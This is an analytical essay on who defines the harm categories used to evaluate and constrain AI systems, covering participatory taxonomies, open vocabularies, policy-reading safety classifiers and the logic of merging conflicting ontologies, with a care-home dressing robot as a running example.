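The volunteers tested their definitions by classifying 39 real incidents, producing over 1,000 labels. A tool measured how far they agreed on each incident, and they revised the definitions where they disagreed. This is better than DisaBench's procedure in one respect, because the people who disagree get to work out why. But the group adopted the agreement score as a measure of progress, and a group that wants the score to rise has a reason to define contested harms narrowly or drop them.

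The volunteers included academics, a lawyer, a government official and a Volkswagen researcher. They were stakeholders in the broad sense, and did not need to have suffered any of the 69 harms to join. When they published the taxonomy, nobody outside the group had tested it. Later papers, including *Reality Check* (2025), cite it, but a citation doesn't show that anyone uses it to classify harms.

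A proposal from King's College London, listed on Manifund, a website where projects seek charitable funding, would involve people who are unlikely to answer an open call. Atmadeep Ghoshal and Martim Brandao want to build a taxonomy of language-model harms with more than 100 informal city workers, farm labourers and slum residents in India. They plan six months of fieldwork and workshops in local languages, after which participants would help test models against the taxonomy. The budget includes £20 for each participant. The listing reports no dedicated funding and no results, so although the project is evidence of a gap, it is not yet evidence that this approach would fill it.

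### Consensus can bury minorities

Neuhaus and Hastings advise groups to aim for unanimity and usually to leave out any term they can't agree on. This is sensible for an ontology of cells, where a delay in adding a term does little damage. But when a harm vocabulary omits a term, nobody checks for that harm, which favors the people who don't mind it.

Unanimity is also hard to reach even when most people agree. Suppose each of twelve people independently has a one in ten chance of objecting to a proposed harm. The chance that nobody objects is 0.9^12, or about 28%, so under a unanimity rule the proposal would fail about 72% of the time.

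One reply is that many disputes are only about names, and an ontology can store several names for the same thing. Another is to record the losing side's position. Mushkani accepts that institutions have to decide, but asks that they do so provisionally, with recorded dissent, minority reports where safe, and a way to reopen the question. DILIGENT's record of arguments would help a patient who wants to raise HoldPerson again next year, but the robot's log will have no entry for it until she succeeds.

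A stronger remedy would be to reverse the default, so that a harm enters the vocabulary as soon as one affected person describes a real case that others can recognise, and the group needs wide agreement to remove it. The list would grow and somebody would have to pay for the extra sensors, but these drawbacks would at least be visible.

### Participants choose themselves

Most care-home residents can't be reached through a disability employee network, whose members have jobs, or an online workshop, which requires managing an hour on a screen. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that their team had no direct experience of being Deaf and relied on workshop participants and the literature. In Montreal, 70 of the 100 organisations didn't take part.

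How much it matters that a group is unrepresentative depends on what the participants are doing. One person can discover a harm whether or not she is typical, so a skewed group can still add good terms to a list. It can't show that the list is complete, and it has a weak claim to rank, merge or veto terms on behalf of people who weren't there. The Montreal workshops therefore provide good support for the 634 concepts but much weaker support for the choice of six.

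Recruiting more broadly helps make the list of harms more complete. *Particip-AI* (Mun, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 295 people in the United States, recruited evenly across five ethnic groups and two age groups. They raised harms that complement the experts' lists, such as distrust of institutions. They were less likely to mention AI's environmental harms or the treatment of the workers who label its data, which experts do discuss. Each group tended to miss harms that the other noticed, which is a reason to ask both. But the survey ran on a website where people answer questions for money, so it too missed anyone who doesn't use such sites.

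### "The community" disagrees with itself

Members of an affected group will disagree even if the group is perfectly recruited. The annotators for *DisaBench* gave their highest ratings to the categories closest to their own disabilities. Whether a word offends also depends on where it is used. "Handicapped" is an official term in French but offensive in English. Kim and colleagues say that two Deaf people may have very different needs and that no single benchmark can cover every experience of disability.

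Critics can fairly conclude that nobody should present such a list as the community's view. That doesn't mean experts should write the list instead, since they would have to make the same contested choices while knowing less about what is at stake.

A specification can also accommodate some disagreements without settling them. If residents disagree about whether a nod counts as agreement, engineers can define personAgreed as true when a resident gives the sign she has chosen for herself. The symbol then has one exact meaning, as a proof requires, even though residents may choose different signs.

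This works because each grip concerns one person. It doesn't help when a single answer has to cover everybody, as when developers of a public benchmark must label a pitying reply harmful or safe. They can overrule some of the people concerned, publish how opinion divided, or keep separate vocabularies for the groups that disagree.

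## Vocabularies that admit new harm categories

People can only name harms that they have encountered or can imagine, and some harms appear only after a system has been in use. For example, users may grieve when a company withdraws a chatbot they have become attached to. *Move Fast and Mend Things* (Rowe, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) found about 8,500 Reddit posts about this. The posts peaked in August 2025, when OpenAI replaced its GPT-4o model, and in February 2026, when it permanently retired the model. A workshop held in 2020 would probably not have listed this harm, whoever attended.

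Some designers conclude that a harm vocabulary should always have a way to admit new terms. If this works, it matters less who wrote the first version, because anyone who was left out can add a term later.

### How a new term gets in

The simplest mechanism is a free-text "other" box. Suppose the care home's incident form has one, and over a month people write "took hold of my arm", "turned her round with no warning" and "grabbed me". Somebody has to read these entries together, notice that they describe the same thing and propose a heading for it. Motnikar and colleagues did this for the career chatbot when they took every failure marked "other" to a workshop.

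The proposal then joins a queue. Reviewers check whether an existing term covers it, agree on a definition and record why they accepted or rejected it.

Version numbers and permanent identifiers keep old records usable after the list changes. If version 2 adds HoldPerson in March, a reader who knows that February's report used version 1 can tell that it shows no HoldPerson cases because the category didn't exist yet. A permanent identifier stays with a concept when its name changes. If "rough handling" has the number 17 and the home renames it "forceful contact", a search for 17 still finds the old reports. If the meaning changes, the concept needs a new number, or people will compare figures for different things.

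Designers can also fix the upper levels of a taxonomy and leave the lower ones open. *In Quest of an Extensible Multi-Level Harm Taxonomy for Adversarial AI* (Khan and Prithula, 2026) does this with HARM66+, which sorts 66 types of harm into 11 categories. Editors can add new harms only as subclasses at the lower levels. Each harm has a dotted code, so an editor could add H.H5.04.01, "held without agreement", under H.H5.04, "loss of individual control, agency, and choice". People who use only the 11 categories would not need to change anything.

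However, H.H5 covers political, legal or expressional harm, which is a poor fit for a complaint about a patient's arm. The obvious alternative is bodily harm and injury, but the robot didn't injure her. The fixed levels therefore determine which category's total includes her complaint, and she can't propose a twelfth category.

Khan and Prithula defend the fixed levels by showing that 11 ethical theories give all the categories at least moderate support. They also ask, for each category, whether removing it would make some harms impossible to express. This test can show whether a category is superfluous, but not whether one is missing. To check for gaps, they map more than 1,500 recorded AI incidents and the harms in 16 major works of science fiction onto the taxonomy, but the categories are so broad that almost any incident will fit somewhere. They expect scholars to refine the lower levels,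 but they describe no way for anyone else to propose a term.

*ASTRA* (Aggarwal, Basotia and colleagues, 2026) is an Indian taxonomy of AI safety risks that groups documented cases, mainly in education and lending, into 37 classes. These include risks that general lists tend to lack, such as caste bias and the exclusion of rural schools whose internet connections are too slow for online lessons. The team plans to publish the taxonomy in versioned files with permanent identifiers and to take public comments through Git, a system that programmers use to track changes. It also wants to collect incidents and local terms through WhatsApp voice notes, which would let people who can't write or don't know Git take part.

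So far the team has worked from published sources, and it doesn't say who would decide which voice notes become classes. But it has already limited *ASTRA* to risks that a new version of the AI system could conceivably reduce, and the stated scope excludes job losses across the economy. A clerk's voice note about losing her job to AI might therefore be rejected, although the published list includes a class for inequality and unemployment. Any open submission process needs some test of relevance, and the people who write that test influence every later proposal.

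### What annotators put in the comment box

*Just a Strange Pic* (2025), a Google study of AI-generated images, provides good evidence that people would use an "other" box. Wang, Díaz and colleagues asked 637 people to rate how harmful 1,000 images were and to say whether each was biased, sexually explicit or violent. The annotators could also comment freely, and they left 5,372 comments.

In many comments, annotators gave reasons that the three categories didn't capture. They wrote about fear, disgust and sadness, and sometimes about the trauma an image might revive in others. Some judged the request separately from the image it produced, for instance when a racist request led to a harmless picture. Others found distorted faces disturbing, though developers usually treat distortion as a quality problem rather than a safety problem.

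Not all of this calls for a new harm category, since a picture can be ugly without being harmful. Wang and colleagues recommend leaving room for comments and asking about distortion separately, but they don't turn the comments into a new list. A third of the annotators never used the comment box, while 90 commented on more than 20 images each, so some had much more influence than others. The researchers read the comments on the most-discussed images first, which is sensible for finding common themes but makes rare ones easy to miss.

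Reviewers can also go wrong by relying on how many people raise a concern. One image request contained a racial slur against Black people. Every Black annotator rated the resulting image safe, and every other annotator rated it unsafe. This is only one image, but it shows how a majority could add a harm to the vocabulary on behalf of a group whose members don't see it as one.

### A taxonomy built from Reddit posts

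An "other" box reaches only people who fill in the form. Rowe and colleagues, most of whom work at Google, instead looked for harms in what people had already written. They collected 5.7 million posts from 1,000 Reddit forums, dated between January 2025 and June 2026, and used a language model to pick out 575,000 about AI harms. The model then built a taxonomy in three steps:

1. It extracted short concepts from a summary of each post, such as "API token leaks", which gave 1.6 million concepts.
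2. It merged them in batches of 200 until about 43,000 remained.
3. It took the 20,000 that appeared in the most posts and arranged them into 12 categories with 47 subcategories.

The model created new categories without starting from an existing taxonomy, then assigned every post to them so the team could see which complaints were growing. The computing cost about $3,500 in total, so repeating the exercise every few months is realistic.

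The team compared the Reddit taxonomy with the MIT AI Risk Repository's 24 subdomains. It fully covered 13 of them, partly covered eight and missed three: environmental harm, the concentration of power, and the welfare and rights of AI systems. It also contained harms that the MIT taxonomy lacks, including grief over lost companions, unfair treatment of gig workers by algorithms and the extra work that employees face when managers adopt AI too early. This is good evidence that ordinary users' accounts can add to an expert list, but they can't replace one, because few people post about a data centre's emissions as a harm they have experienced.

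The categories are less reliable than the size of the data suggests. In a check of 50 posts that the model had identified as describing AI harms, 30% did not describe any. If that rate holds throughout, about 170,000 of the 575,000 posts don't describe AI harms. Two researchers who checked the assigned categories agreed only 72% of the time before they discussed their differences.

The third step is a bigger problem for small groups. More than half of the merged concepts never reached the final prompt because too few posts mentioned them. Some posts were about power and the environment, but not enough to form a category. Reddit's users are disproportionately young, male, American and highly educated, so posts about a harm to care-home residents would probably be rare, however serious the harm. Rowe and colleagues acknowledge the skew and describe their method as a way to scout for harms that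 other researchers should then study in depth.

The people who wrote the posts had no part in naming the categories, so they couldn't object that "user frustration", which the model applied to 45% of the posts, was too mild a term for what had happened to them. A new run would also build its categories from scratch, so figures from different runs might not be comparable unless somebody mapped one set of categories onto the other.

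### Classifiers that read a written policy

Naming a new harm achieves little if software can't detect it. Developers traditionally train a safety classifier on thousands of examples labelled safe or unsafe. The classifier learns the underlying policy only through these labels, so adding a category requires new examples and more training.

OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) presented two models that take a developer's policy and a piece of text each time they are used, and reason about whether the text breaks the policy. A care home could write "flag any report of the robot holding someone who has not agreed" and run the model over its nurses' notes the same afternoon. OpenAI recommends this approach for harms that are new or changing. It is slower and needs more computing power than a traditional classifier. A classifier trained on tens of thousands of good examples may also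 be more accurate.

Later systems take different routes to the same end:

- *Shieldstral* (2026) turns each safety concern into a yes-or-no question about the content.
- *SingGuard* (2026) and *Nemotron 3.5 Content Safety Moderator* (2026) come with a standard taxonomy to which an operator can add rules, much as HARM66+ leaves its lower levels open.
- *Case as Judge* (2026) compares new content with a library of past decisions, and moderators change the policy by editing the library.

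The evidence that such models can handle unfamiliar categories is mixed. In OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025), the 120b model classified 46.3% of inputs correctly under all of several policies, slightly more than OpenAI's much larger GPT-5. But OpenAI doesn't say whether any of the policies was new to the model.

A more direct test is the one by Zhang, He and colleagues (2026), in *SafePyramid*. They wrote policies of about 20 rules each for 1,000 conversations and asked 15 models which rules each conversation broke. GPT-5.5 did best. It found exactly the right set of rules in:

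- 54.0% of cases when each rule stood alone;
- 35.3% when some rules had exceptions or extra conditions;
- 12.9% when the researchers rewrote the rules using invented concepts that the policy itself defined.

The scoring is strict, because a model that finds four out of five broken rules gets no credit. Real new harms are also more familiar than invented ones, since most people and models already have some concept of grief, for example. But the drop from 35.3% to 12.9% suggests that models rely heavily on familiar concepts. This matters if a care home gives an ordinary word its own meaning, for instance by deciding that a nod does not count as agreement. Newer models may do better.

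*PolicyShiftGuard* (Song, Xu et al., 2026) tests whether models change their verdict on an image when only the policy changes. On 12 policies kept out of training, Llama Guard 4, a classifier trained on a fixed taxonomy, scored 1.1 out of 100. The best general model, Gemini 3 Flash Preview, scored 55.9. The team's own model scored 70.4 after training on pairs of policies in which one allowed an image that the other blocked. But the policies change what is allowed within seven familiar categories, such as whether nudity is acceptable in a medical picture, and the researchers computed the right answers from a list of image features chosen in advance. The test therefore shows that a model can learn to apply changed rules within known categories, but not that it can recognise a new kind of harm.

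*Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (2026) tested models on the written policy of the social network Bluesky. Llama Guard 4 did worse than the general model it was built from, even when given the full policy. Classifiers designed to adapt to new policies caught more violations but also flagged too much acceptable content.

With these models, a company can no longer cite months of retraining as a reason not to add a harm category. But the developer writes the policy, so no one else gains the power to add one. Formal specifications benefit less from these models, because a new symbol still needs a fixed meaning and a sensor, and engineers must also work out how it affects existing proofs.

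### Childcare on OpenStreetMap and properties on Wikidata

Two older projects let almost anyone add to their vocabularies. OpenStreetMap is a world map made by volunteers, who describe places with tags such as "amenity=kindergarten". Mappers may enter any tag they like. They can also formally propose a tag for other contributors to discuss and vote on. Editing programs are more likely to offer an approved tag in their menus, and maps are more likely to display it.

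*Gender and the GeoWeb* (2013), by the geographer Monica Stephens, describes how OpenStreetMap voters rejected a proposed tag for childcare, partly because they thought the kindergarten tag already covered it. The map's contributors were mostly men, and it already distinguished several kinds of bar and sexual entertainment venue. Stephens argued that the contributors' lives shaped which distinctions they thought worth making.

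The voters' objection had some basis, since overlapping tags make data harder to use, which is why the OBO Foundry forbids overlapping ontologies. But a kindergarten may not take babies or stay open until a parent finishes work, and the people who most needed the distinction were poorly represented in the vote. One rejected tag doesn't prove that more women voters would have changed the result, but it shows that an open vote can have the same gaps in representation as a closed committee.

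Mappers kept using the childcare tag despite the vote, and it is now common. OpenStreetMap's openness helped in the end because it let them do this. Patients, by contrast, can't type HoldPerson into the dressing robot's log.

Wikidata, the shared database behind Wikipedia, is more restrictive. Anyone can create an item, which is an entry for a thing or an idea. But new properties, which link or describe items, such as "date of birth", must be proposed and discussed publicly. If a proposal gets enough support, an administrator or an editor with special permission creates the property and gives it a permanent number.

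An editor could therefore create an item for "unwanted handling" in a minute. But to record whom a robot had held without agreement, she might need a new property, and would have to persuade experienced editors that the existing ones were inadequate. This caution is reasonable because many programs depend on the properties. As a result, though, newcomers can easily add items but have much less say over what anyone can record about those items.

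In both projects, anyone can make a proposal, but the people who know the procedure and have time to follow it make the decision. Most patients in a care home lack the knowledge or the time. Outsiders have sometimes changed official classifications by campaigning, but that also takes time and organisation.

### Overload, abuse and categories that nobody enforces

An open queue can receive more proposals than its reviewers can read, and many may be duplicates, as in the MIT AI Risk Repository. Language models can group similar reports, but they may merge distinct harms, as OpenStreetMap voters nearly did when they considered merging childcare into kindergarten. Reviewers who start with the most frequent complaints will reach those from small groups last. They could set aside some time for serious harms that only one or two people have reported.

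People can also abuse the queue. A manufacturer could bury an awkward proposal under hundreds of trivial ones, and a campaign could submit the same complaint under many names. Language models make both easy. Asking for names would discourage such abuse, but it would also discourage a resident from complaining about staff she depends on. Reviewers could ask for evidence of a real incident, as long as they accept a witness's word. If they insisted on proof from the robot's log, they would reject the complaint about Tuesday.

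Even after a category is accepted, it may have no effect. A thirteenth hazard would not affect any AILuminate grade until someone wrote another 1,000 prompts. OpenAI lets developers decide whether to act on what gpt-oss-safeguard flags. A care home could add HoldPerson to its list and collect reports for years without changing which robot it buys.

One remedy is to attach a duty to each new term. Once reviewers accept a harm, the manufacturer would have, say, six months to start testing for it or publish its reasons for refusing. *ASTRA* comes closest to this, with a plan to link every risk to the relevant laws so that auditors know what to check, but a harm that no law covers yet would have no link.

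## Several vocabularies side by side

A vocabulary that accepts new terms still gives each term one official definition. For example, if the reviewers define "loss of dignity" as the robot gripping a patient who hasn't recently consented, the definition won't cover the robot undressing a patient in view of the corridor. Pluralists argue that some groups categorize the world so differently that merging their terms loses what one group means. They would let the groups keep separate vocabularies.

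The reviewers could list two harms instead of one. This often works, so the pluralist has to point to cases where it doesn't.

### Jaguars and mushrooms

*Overlapping Ontologies and Indigenous Knowledge*, by the philosopher David Ludwig, describes both kinds of case. The Tzeltal Maya of Mexico call the jaguar *Balam* and zoologists call it *Panthera onca*, but both names refer to the same animal. A Tzeltal hunter may know the smell of its droppings and a zoologist its genes, so each can learn from the other. In Alaska, scientists who counted bowhead whales by sight estimated fewer than 3,000. Indigenous hunters objected that the count missed whales travelling under the ice, and a new census that took this into account found 6,000 to 8,000.

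The Tzeltal also recognise a kind of mushroom called *Tsa' wakax*, which is usually small, brownish and inedible, and grows on grassland between June and October. In the highlands of Chiapas these properties go together, so a person who notices some of them can infer the rest. They may not go together elsewhere, and Western mycology has no such kind. A merged list that sorts the mushrooms by species would still include them all, but it would lose the group that people use to tell which ones not to eat.

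The same might be true of harms. Suppose residents of a care home use "being processed" to describe a morning when the robot washes, dresses and moves someone without pausing to let her object. Under a general taxonomy, the contact, the speed and the silence might fall under three separate headings, with nothing seriously wrong under any of them.

Ludwig thinks outsiders can understand such terms. A mycologist could learn to recognise *Tsa' wakax* by taking Tzeltal purposes seriously. But projects to integrate knowledge tend to keep only what is useful to Western scientists. Ludwig therefore wants integration where kinds overlap, together with a political right to "ontological self-determination". This position is weaker and more believable than the claim that merging always destroys meaning.

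Numerical measures can conflict too. Suppose a tool predicts which patients will fall on two wards of 100 patients each. On the first ward 50 patients fall, and on the second 20. On both wards the tool catches 80% of the patients who fall, and 80% of its warnings are correct. It therefore gives false alarms for 10 of the 50 patients who don't fall on the first ward (20%), but for only 4 of the 80 on the second (5%). The tool is fair if fairness means equally reliable warnings, but not if it means equal rates of false alarm. When the wards have different rates of falls, only a tool with perfect predictions can meet both definitions and also catch the same share of falls on each ward.

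In *Embracing Contradiction*, Dai and Xiao (2025) argue that developers should keep such conflicting measures, because each reflects some group's idea of fairness and dropping one leaves that group unrepresented.

### Fluid ontologies

Srinivasan and Huang (2005), in *Fluid Ontologies for Digital Museums*, wanted online archives whose categories could change with the interests of the people who used them. For one project, Village Voice, Somali refugees in the Boston area recorded video stories. They watched the videos together and stopped the tape whenever a story raised something that mattered to them. One video showed teenagers dancing to hip hop at a party. Some participants thought it disrespectful to Islam, while most of the young people disagreed. The group added religious tradition, sexuality and generational differences to its ontology, which recorded what the disagreement was about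 without settling it.

Village Voice still had a single ontology, agreed by consensus. Eventspace, a second project, was more pluralistic. Students at Harvard posted artworks and designs, and each student could arrange everyone's work in their own view, which others could browse. The archive offered 20 to 25 of these views as well as three standard ones.

Srinivasan and Huang asked about 100 community members to try Village Voice and a version that sorted the stories by their most frequent words. People spent an average of 967 seconds on Village Voice and 263 on the other version, and played three clips instead of one. This large difference shows that people browsed for longer, but not that the ontology gave them power over anything. Eventspace had no comparable test. A museum also has an easier task than a robot, because it can keep two arrangements of the same pictures indefinitely, while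 a robot has to either close its gripper or leave it open.

### Putting a harm taxonomy into local terms

Kennedy and Vargas Campos (2024), in *Vernacularizing Taxonomies of Harm is Essential for Operationalizing Holistic AI Safety*, apply a related idea to AI. They borrow the word "vernacularize" from the anthropologist Sally Engle Merry, who used it for the way communities adopt human rights in terms that make sense locally. In translation, specialists look for local equivalents of a fixed doctrine, whereas in vernacularization the community takes what it finds useful and reworks it to fit its own norms.

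Their case is education. They identify four ways in which schools differ from the rest of society:

- Pupils accept more surveillance from teachers, but need room to make mistakes safely.
- Teachers' authority depends on their role in organising learning.
- Pupils learn partly by watching one another.
- Education aims to change people and society, and not merely to reproduce them.

Kennedy and Vargas Campos then rework "misinformation harms", which general taxonomies define as false or misleading information that gives people false beliefs. For schools they rename it "accuracy, authenticity and treatment harms". The new category also includes weaker relationships between pupils and teachers, less trust in teaching, and lost chances for pupils to develop. They also point out that teachers are likely to take the blame when software teaches something false. An auditor using only the general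 definition would probably count wrong answers and miss the effects on teachers.

The example shows that a local vocabulary can direct attention to different harms. However, Kennedy and Vargas Campos worked it out themselves from research on education, and present it only as a plausible result. They say that communities drive vernacularization, so a real test would need pupils and teachers. They acknowledge that the process takes time and money, and that communities which researchers have harmed before may not want to take part.

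They would keep the general taxonomies for law and policy. A school and a regulator would then have separate lists, and somebody would have to relate the two.

### Contexts, mappings and shared frameworks

Computer scientists have several ways to keep vocabularies separate but usable together. The simplest is to give each its own context. Cyc, a huge database of common-sense knowledge that Douglas Lenat began in 1984, divides its statements into microtheories. Each microtheory should be consistent, but two may contradict each other, because a statement holds only in its own context. For example, vampires can exist in the *Dracula* microtheory but not in the real-world one. Similarly, one care home's microtheory could state that an unasked grip is a harm and another's that it isn't, while both inherit the same facts about grippers and arms.

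Contexts alone don't let an inspector compare the homes, which requires mappings. Alexander Borgida and Luciano Serafini worked out a precise form of these in distributed description logics (2003). Description logics are formal languages for stating how categories relate, and in the distributed version each ontology keeps its own axioms. Let r be a link from the cases in a home's records to the cases in an inspector's. An engineer might write two mappings:

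- Everything the inspector calls ForcedContact is linked to something the home calls UnaskedGrip.
- Anything linked to what the home calls a Violation is something the inspector calls Reportable.

Suppose the home also has an axiom that every UnaskedGrip is a Violation. Then:

ForcedContact ⊆ r(UnaskedGrip) ⊆ r(Violation) ⊆ Reportable

The inspector's ontology now implies that all forced contact is reportable, although no inspector wrote that rule. Nothing passes the other way unless somebody writes mappings for it, so the home can inform the inspector without adopting the inspector's axioms.

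The two vocabularies might also use different logics, for example if the dressing rules have time limits and the inspector's ontology has none. From the late 1970s, Joseph Goguen and Rod Burstall developed a general account of what a logic is, which they called an institution. An institution has signatures, sentences written in those signatures, models that make sentences true or false, and translations from one signature to another. These must meet one condition. Let σ translate signature A into signature B, φ be a sentence in A, and M a model for B. Then:

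M satisfies σ(φ) if and only if M, read back through σ, satisfies φ.

Suppose σ translates one home's RoughGrip as another home's HoldPerson. An engineer can translate the first home's rule and check it against the second home's records, or read those records in the first home's terms and check the original rule. Both checks must give the same answer. But this condition holds for bad translations as well as good ones, so the engineer can't use it to check whether RoughGrip means HoldPerson.

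DOL is a language that puts this theory to practical use. The Object Management Group, an industry consortium that sets software standards, published it as a standard in 2018. An engineer can use DOL to combine ontologies written in different logics, state mappings between them, and have software check whether the combination is consistent.

### Parallel taxonomies and IBM's risk atlas

The AI Incident Database already uses more than one vocabulary. One of its taxonomies, from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, records what harm occurred and to whom. Another records the system's goal, the methods it used and the technical failure behind the incident. An incident can have labels from both, and neither team has to accept the other's headings. Keeping both is easy because the database only describes incidents and doesn't set rules for what a system may do.

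IBM goes further and writes mappings between vocabularies. Its AI Risk Atlas catalogues risks from AI models, and open-source software links the entries to other lists, including the MIT AI Risk Repository and a framework from the US standards institute NIST. Each link has a label such as "exact match", "close match", "broader" or "narrower". The labels come from a web standard that lets software chain exact matches but not close ones, because two terms that are both close to a third may be far from each other.

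A company that has tested a model against one vocabulary can use links between vocabularies to see how much of another it has covered. Linking every pair among ten vocabularies would take 45 sets of links, whereas linking nine of them to a central one takes nine. But linking through a central vocabulary loses any distinctions that the central one doesn't make. If "being processed" and "rough handling" are both linked to "physical harm" as narrower terms, the links don't show how the two relate to each other.

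### CatColab and ARIA's meta-ontology

ARIA supports work on Topos Institute's *CatColab*, an online tool in which people build formal models together. Its developers want models in different languages to work together "without privileging any viewpoint as primary". *CatColab v0.6* (2026) announced that users can join models in each of the tool's languages by sharing variables. For example, one person might model a care home's admissions and another its staffing, and they could join the models by sharing the variable for the number of residents. The result makes sense only if both people count residents in the same way, including whether they count those who are away in hospital.

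The meta-ontology in Ammann's programme thesis of May 2026 is a more ambitious version of this. Engineers already have many modelling languages, including differential equations and Petri nets, which are diagrams of how a process moves between states. Ammann argues that building the toolkit around any one of them would limit what the programme could later cover, so the meta-ontology should be a common base for expressing, combining and refining them all. It draws on category theory, which studies mathematical objects through the relations between them. It also has to handle uncertainty both with and without known probabilities. Ammann compares the ambition to Edgar Codd's relational model of 1970, which became the foundation of most modern databases.

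The meta-ontology could hold the harm vocabularies of two care homes that disagree about whether gripping a resident without asking counts as harm, but the robot would still need a way to determine which vocabulary to follow.

### Three groups vote on bed rails

One suggestion is to let the groups vote on each statement and give the robot the result. Suppose three groups consider whether bed rails are a harm. A dash means that an ontology leaves out a statement, not that anyone denies it.

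| | Group 1 | Group 2 | Group 3 | Majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bed rails are restraints | accepts | – | accepts | accepts |
| Restraints are harms | accepts | accepts | – | accepts |
| Bed rails are harms | accepts | – | – | – |

Each group's position is reasonable, but the majority accepts two of the statements and leaves out the third, which those two imply. A verifier using the merged list would conclude that bed rails are harms, although only one group accepted that.

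In *Ontology Merging as Social Choice*, Porello and Endriss (2014) study this kind of failure, which has long been familiar from votes by panels of judges. The case above isn't a contradiction, because leaving out a statement is different from denying it. But Porello and Endriss show that majorities can also contradict themselves. Suppose groups 2 and 3 add that bed rails are not harms, and everyone agrees that the ward has a bed rail. Group 2 can stay consistent by denying that rails are restraints, and group 3 by denying that all restraints are harms. Majorities now accept that rails are restraints, that restraints are harms and that rails aren't harms. In standard logic anything follows from a contradiction, so a verifier could use this list to prove any statement.

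The problem goes beyond majority voting. Porello and Endriss consider every possible rule for turning several ontologies into one, and set four conditions:

- **Anonymity:** all groups count equally.
- **Neutrality:** two statements with the same supporters get the same treatment.
- **Independence:** whether a statement gets in depends only on who accepts it.
- **Semantic unanimity:** anything that follows from every group's ontology also follows from the merged one.

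They prove that only two rules always meet all four. One accepts whatever any group accepts, and the other accepts every statement under consideration, even those nobody supports. Neither prevents contradictions. A rule that meets anonymity and slightly weaker forms of neutrality and independence can accept only what every group accepts if the merged ontology must always be consistent and include any supported statement it implies.

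Majority voting violates the fourth condition in a way that matters for harm vocabularies. Suppose three homes agree that "grip", "hold" and "grab" mean the same thing, but each uses a different one of these words to record Tuesday's incident. Every home's ontology implies that the robot gripped the patient, but each record has the support of only one home. A majority vote therefore keeps the synonyms and drops all three records of the incident.

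Majority voting is safe if every contradictory set of statements contains two that contradict each other directly. Any two majorities have a member in common, and that member would have had to accept both. The bed-rail contradiction takes three disputed statements, so this protection fails. Porello and Endriss describe three other ways out, each of which gives up at least one of the conditions:

1. **Add statements in order of support, and skip any that would cause a contradiction.** In the bed-rail case, the three disputed statements with majorities have two supporters each. The rule for breaking ties therefore decides whether bed rails are harms.
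2. **Choose the consistent ontology that leaves out the fewest statements**, counting a statement once for each group that holds it. Here this means adopting group 1's whole ontology, at a cost of two omissions. Every alternative costs at least three. The merged ontology then says that bed rails are harms, although two of the three groups deny it.
3. **Settle general rules before facts about particular objects, or the reverse.** This doesn't help with the bed rails, because the whole dispute is about general rules.

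The second method gives group 1 its way only because that group wrote down a conclusion that already followed from its other statements. Without that conclusion, three answers would have tied at two omissions each. Groups would therefore have a reason to pad their ontologies with redundant statements. Porello and Endriss describe their methods as simple building blocks that aren't ready for practical use.

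They also assume that the groups already share a vocabulary. The vote can go wrong even if everyone means the same thing by "restraint", and if they don't, its result is even harder to interpret. Ammann's programme is interested in bargaining methods for combining stakeholders' preferences. These suit a question such as how long a patient may wait, where groups that want ten and fifteen minutes can settle on twelve, but there is no such midpoint on whether a bed rail is a restraint.

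### Forbidding what any group names, or only what all do

Keeping the vocabularies separate avoids the vote, but the robot still has to act. Its makers could forbid anything that counts as a harm in any of the vocabularies. A small group would then get protection without having to persuade anyone else, but the robot may become useless. If each of ten vocabularies wrongly covered 5% of acceptable actions, independently of the others, together they would forbid 1 − 0.95^10, or about 40%, of those actions. Real vocabularies overlap, so the figure would probably be lower.

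The prohibitions may also conflict. If leaving a patient undressed after nine o'clock is neglect in one vocabulary, and dressing a patient who hasn't answered is a violation in another, the robot can't avoid harming a silent, undressed patient after nine under one vocabulary or the other.

Forbidding only what every vocabulary includes would leave the robot free to do more, and few people would dispute the remaining prohibitions. But if each of ten vocabularies independently includes 80% of real harms, only 0.8^10, or about 11%, will appear in all ten. Of the three care homes that counted different things, one didn't count a gentle grip without permission, so the robot could keep gripping people that way in all three. A manufacturer could also weaken the protection by inviting a group with a very short list. This rule is the worst option for people with unusual complaints, whom pluralists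 most want to help.

When harms are a matter of degree, a compromise may be possible. Dai and Xiao cite work on 18 real datasets that found many models that came close to satisfying several conflicting definitions of fairness at once. A manufacturer could similarly keep the rates of several harms low without bringing any of them to zero. This would do little to satisfy a patient who thinks that being gripped even once without being asked is unacceptable.

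The third option is to choose by place, so that each home's vocabulary governs the robot there. A paper summarised by KLI, an Austrian research institute, makes a political case for something similar. It argues that many Indigenous ontologies can be legal orders in their own right and that modern institutions risk diluting them by translating them, and it considers spaces of sovereignty where these ontologies could govern.

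Choosing the robot's vocabulary by place avoids both a very long list of prohibitions and a very short one. But each home needs its own specification, sensors and proof, and a resident who moves to another home may lose a protection. Somebody must also decide whose vocabulary counts as the home's, and residents who disagree with their neighbours are still a minority within their home. Where a harm concerns one person at a time, the robot could follow that person's vocabulary instead, just as each resident might choose her own sign of agreement.

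An auditor can still count harms under every vocabulary, whichever one governs the robot. Residents of one home would then at least see which of the robot's actions toward them another home forbids.

### Who writes the mappings and the host language

Critics can object that pluralism only moves the power to decide. Several vocabularies may look more democratic than one while a few specialists control how they connect. For example, the inspector's new rule about forced contact came from two mappings and another organisation's axiom. An engineer could have prevented the rule by labelling the terms "related" instead, and few patients would ever have noticed.

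The language that hosts the vocabularies also favours some kinds of model over others. Patterson (2026), in *0001 Set-theoretic models of double theories*, a design note for CatColab, observed that many scientific models, especially quantitative ones, didn't fit the mathematical structure on which the tool relied, and proposed a way to accommodate them. The developers, who had wanted to favour no viewpoint, could see the problem because they understood the mathematics, but a resident whose complaint didn't fit would probably have concluded that she had expressed it badly.

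Ammann's programme lists 22 projects to define its languages for world models and specifications. The project leaders work mainly in mathematics and computer science, and no project title mentions harms or affected groups. One of them, Calinescu, has worked with lawyers and ethicists on SLEEC rules, and the programme has a separate strand for social scientists. But the people who decide what the common base can express are nearly all specialists in formal methods.

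Ink & Switch's *changing the frame*, an essay from the CatColab project, accepts that every formal model sits within a frame that makes some statements easy and prevents others, and proposes making frames easier to change. In its example, airline records repeat each airport's city, state and country in several tables. A person asks a language model to make "airport" its own type, so that each fact about an airport is recorded only once. A care home could do the same with agreement, which might begin as a yes or no recorded for each grip and become its own type, with a date, a scope and a person who can withdraw it.

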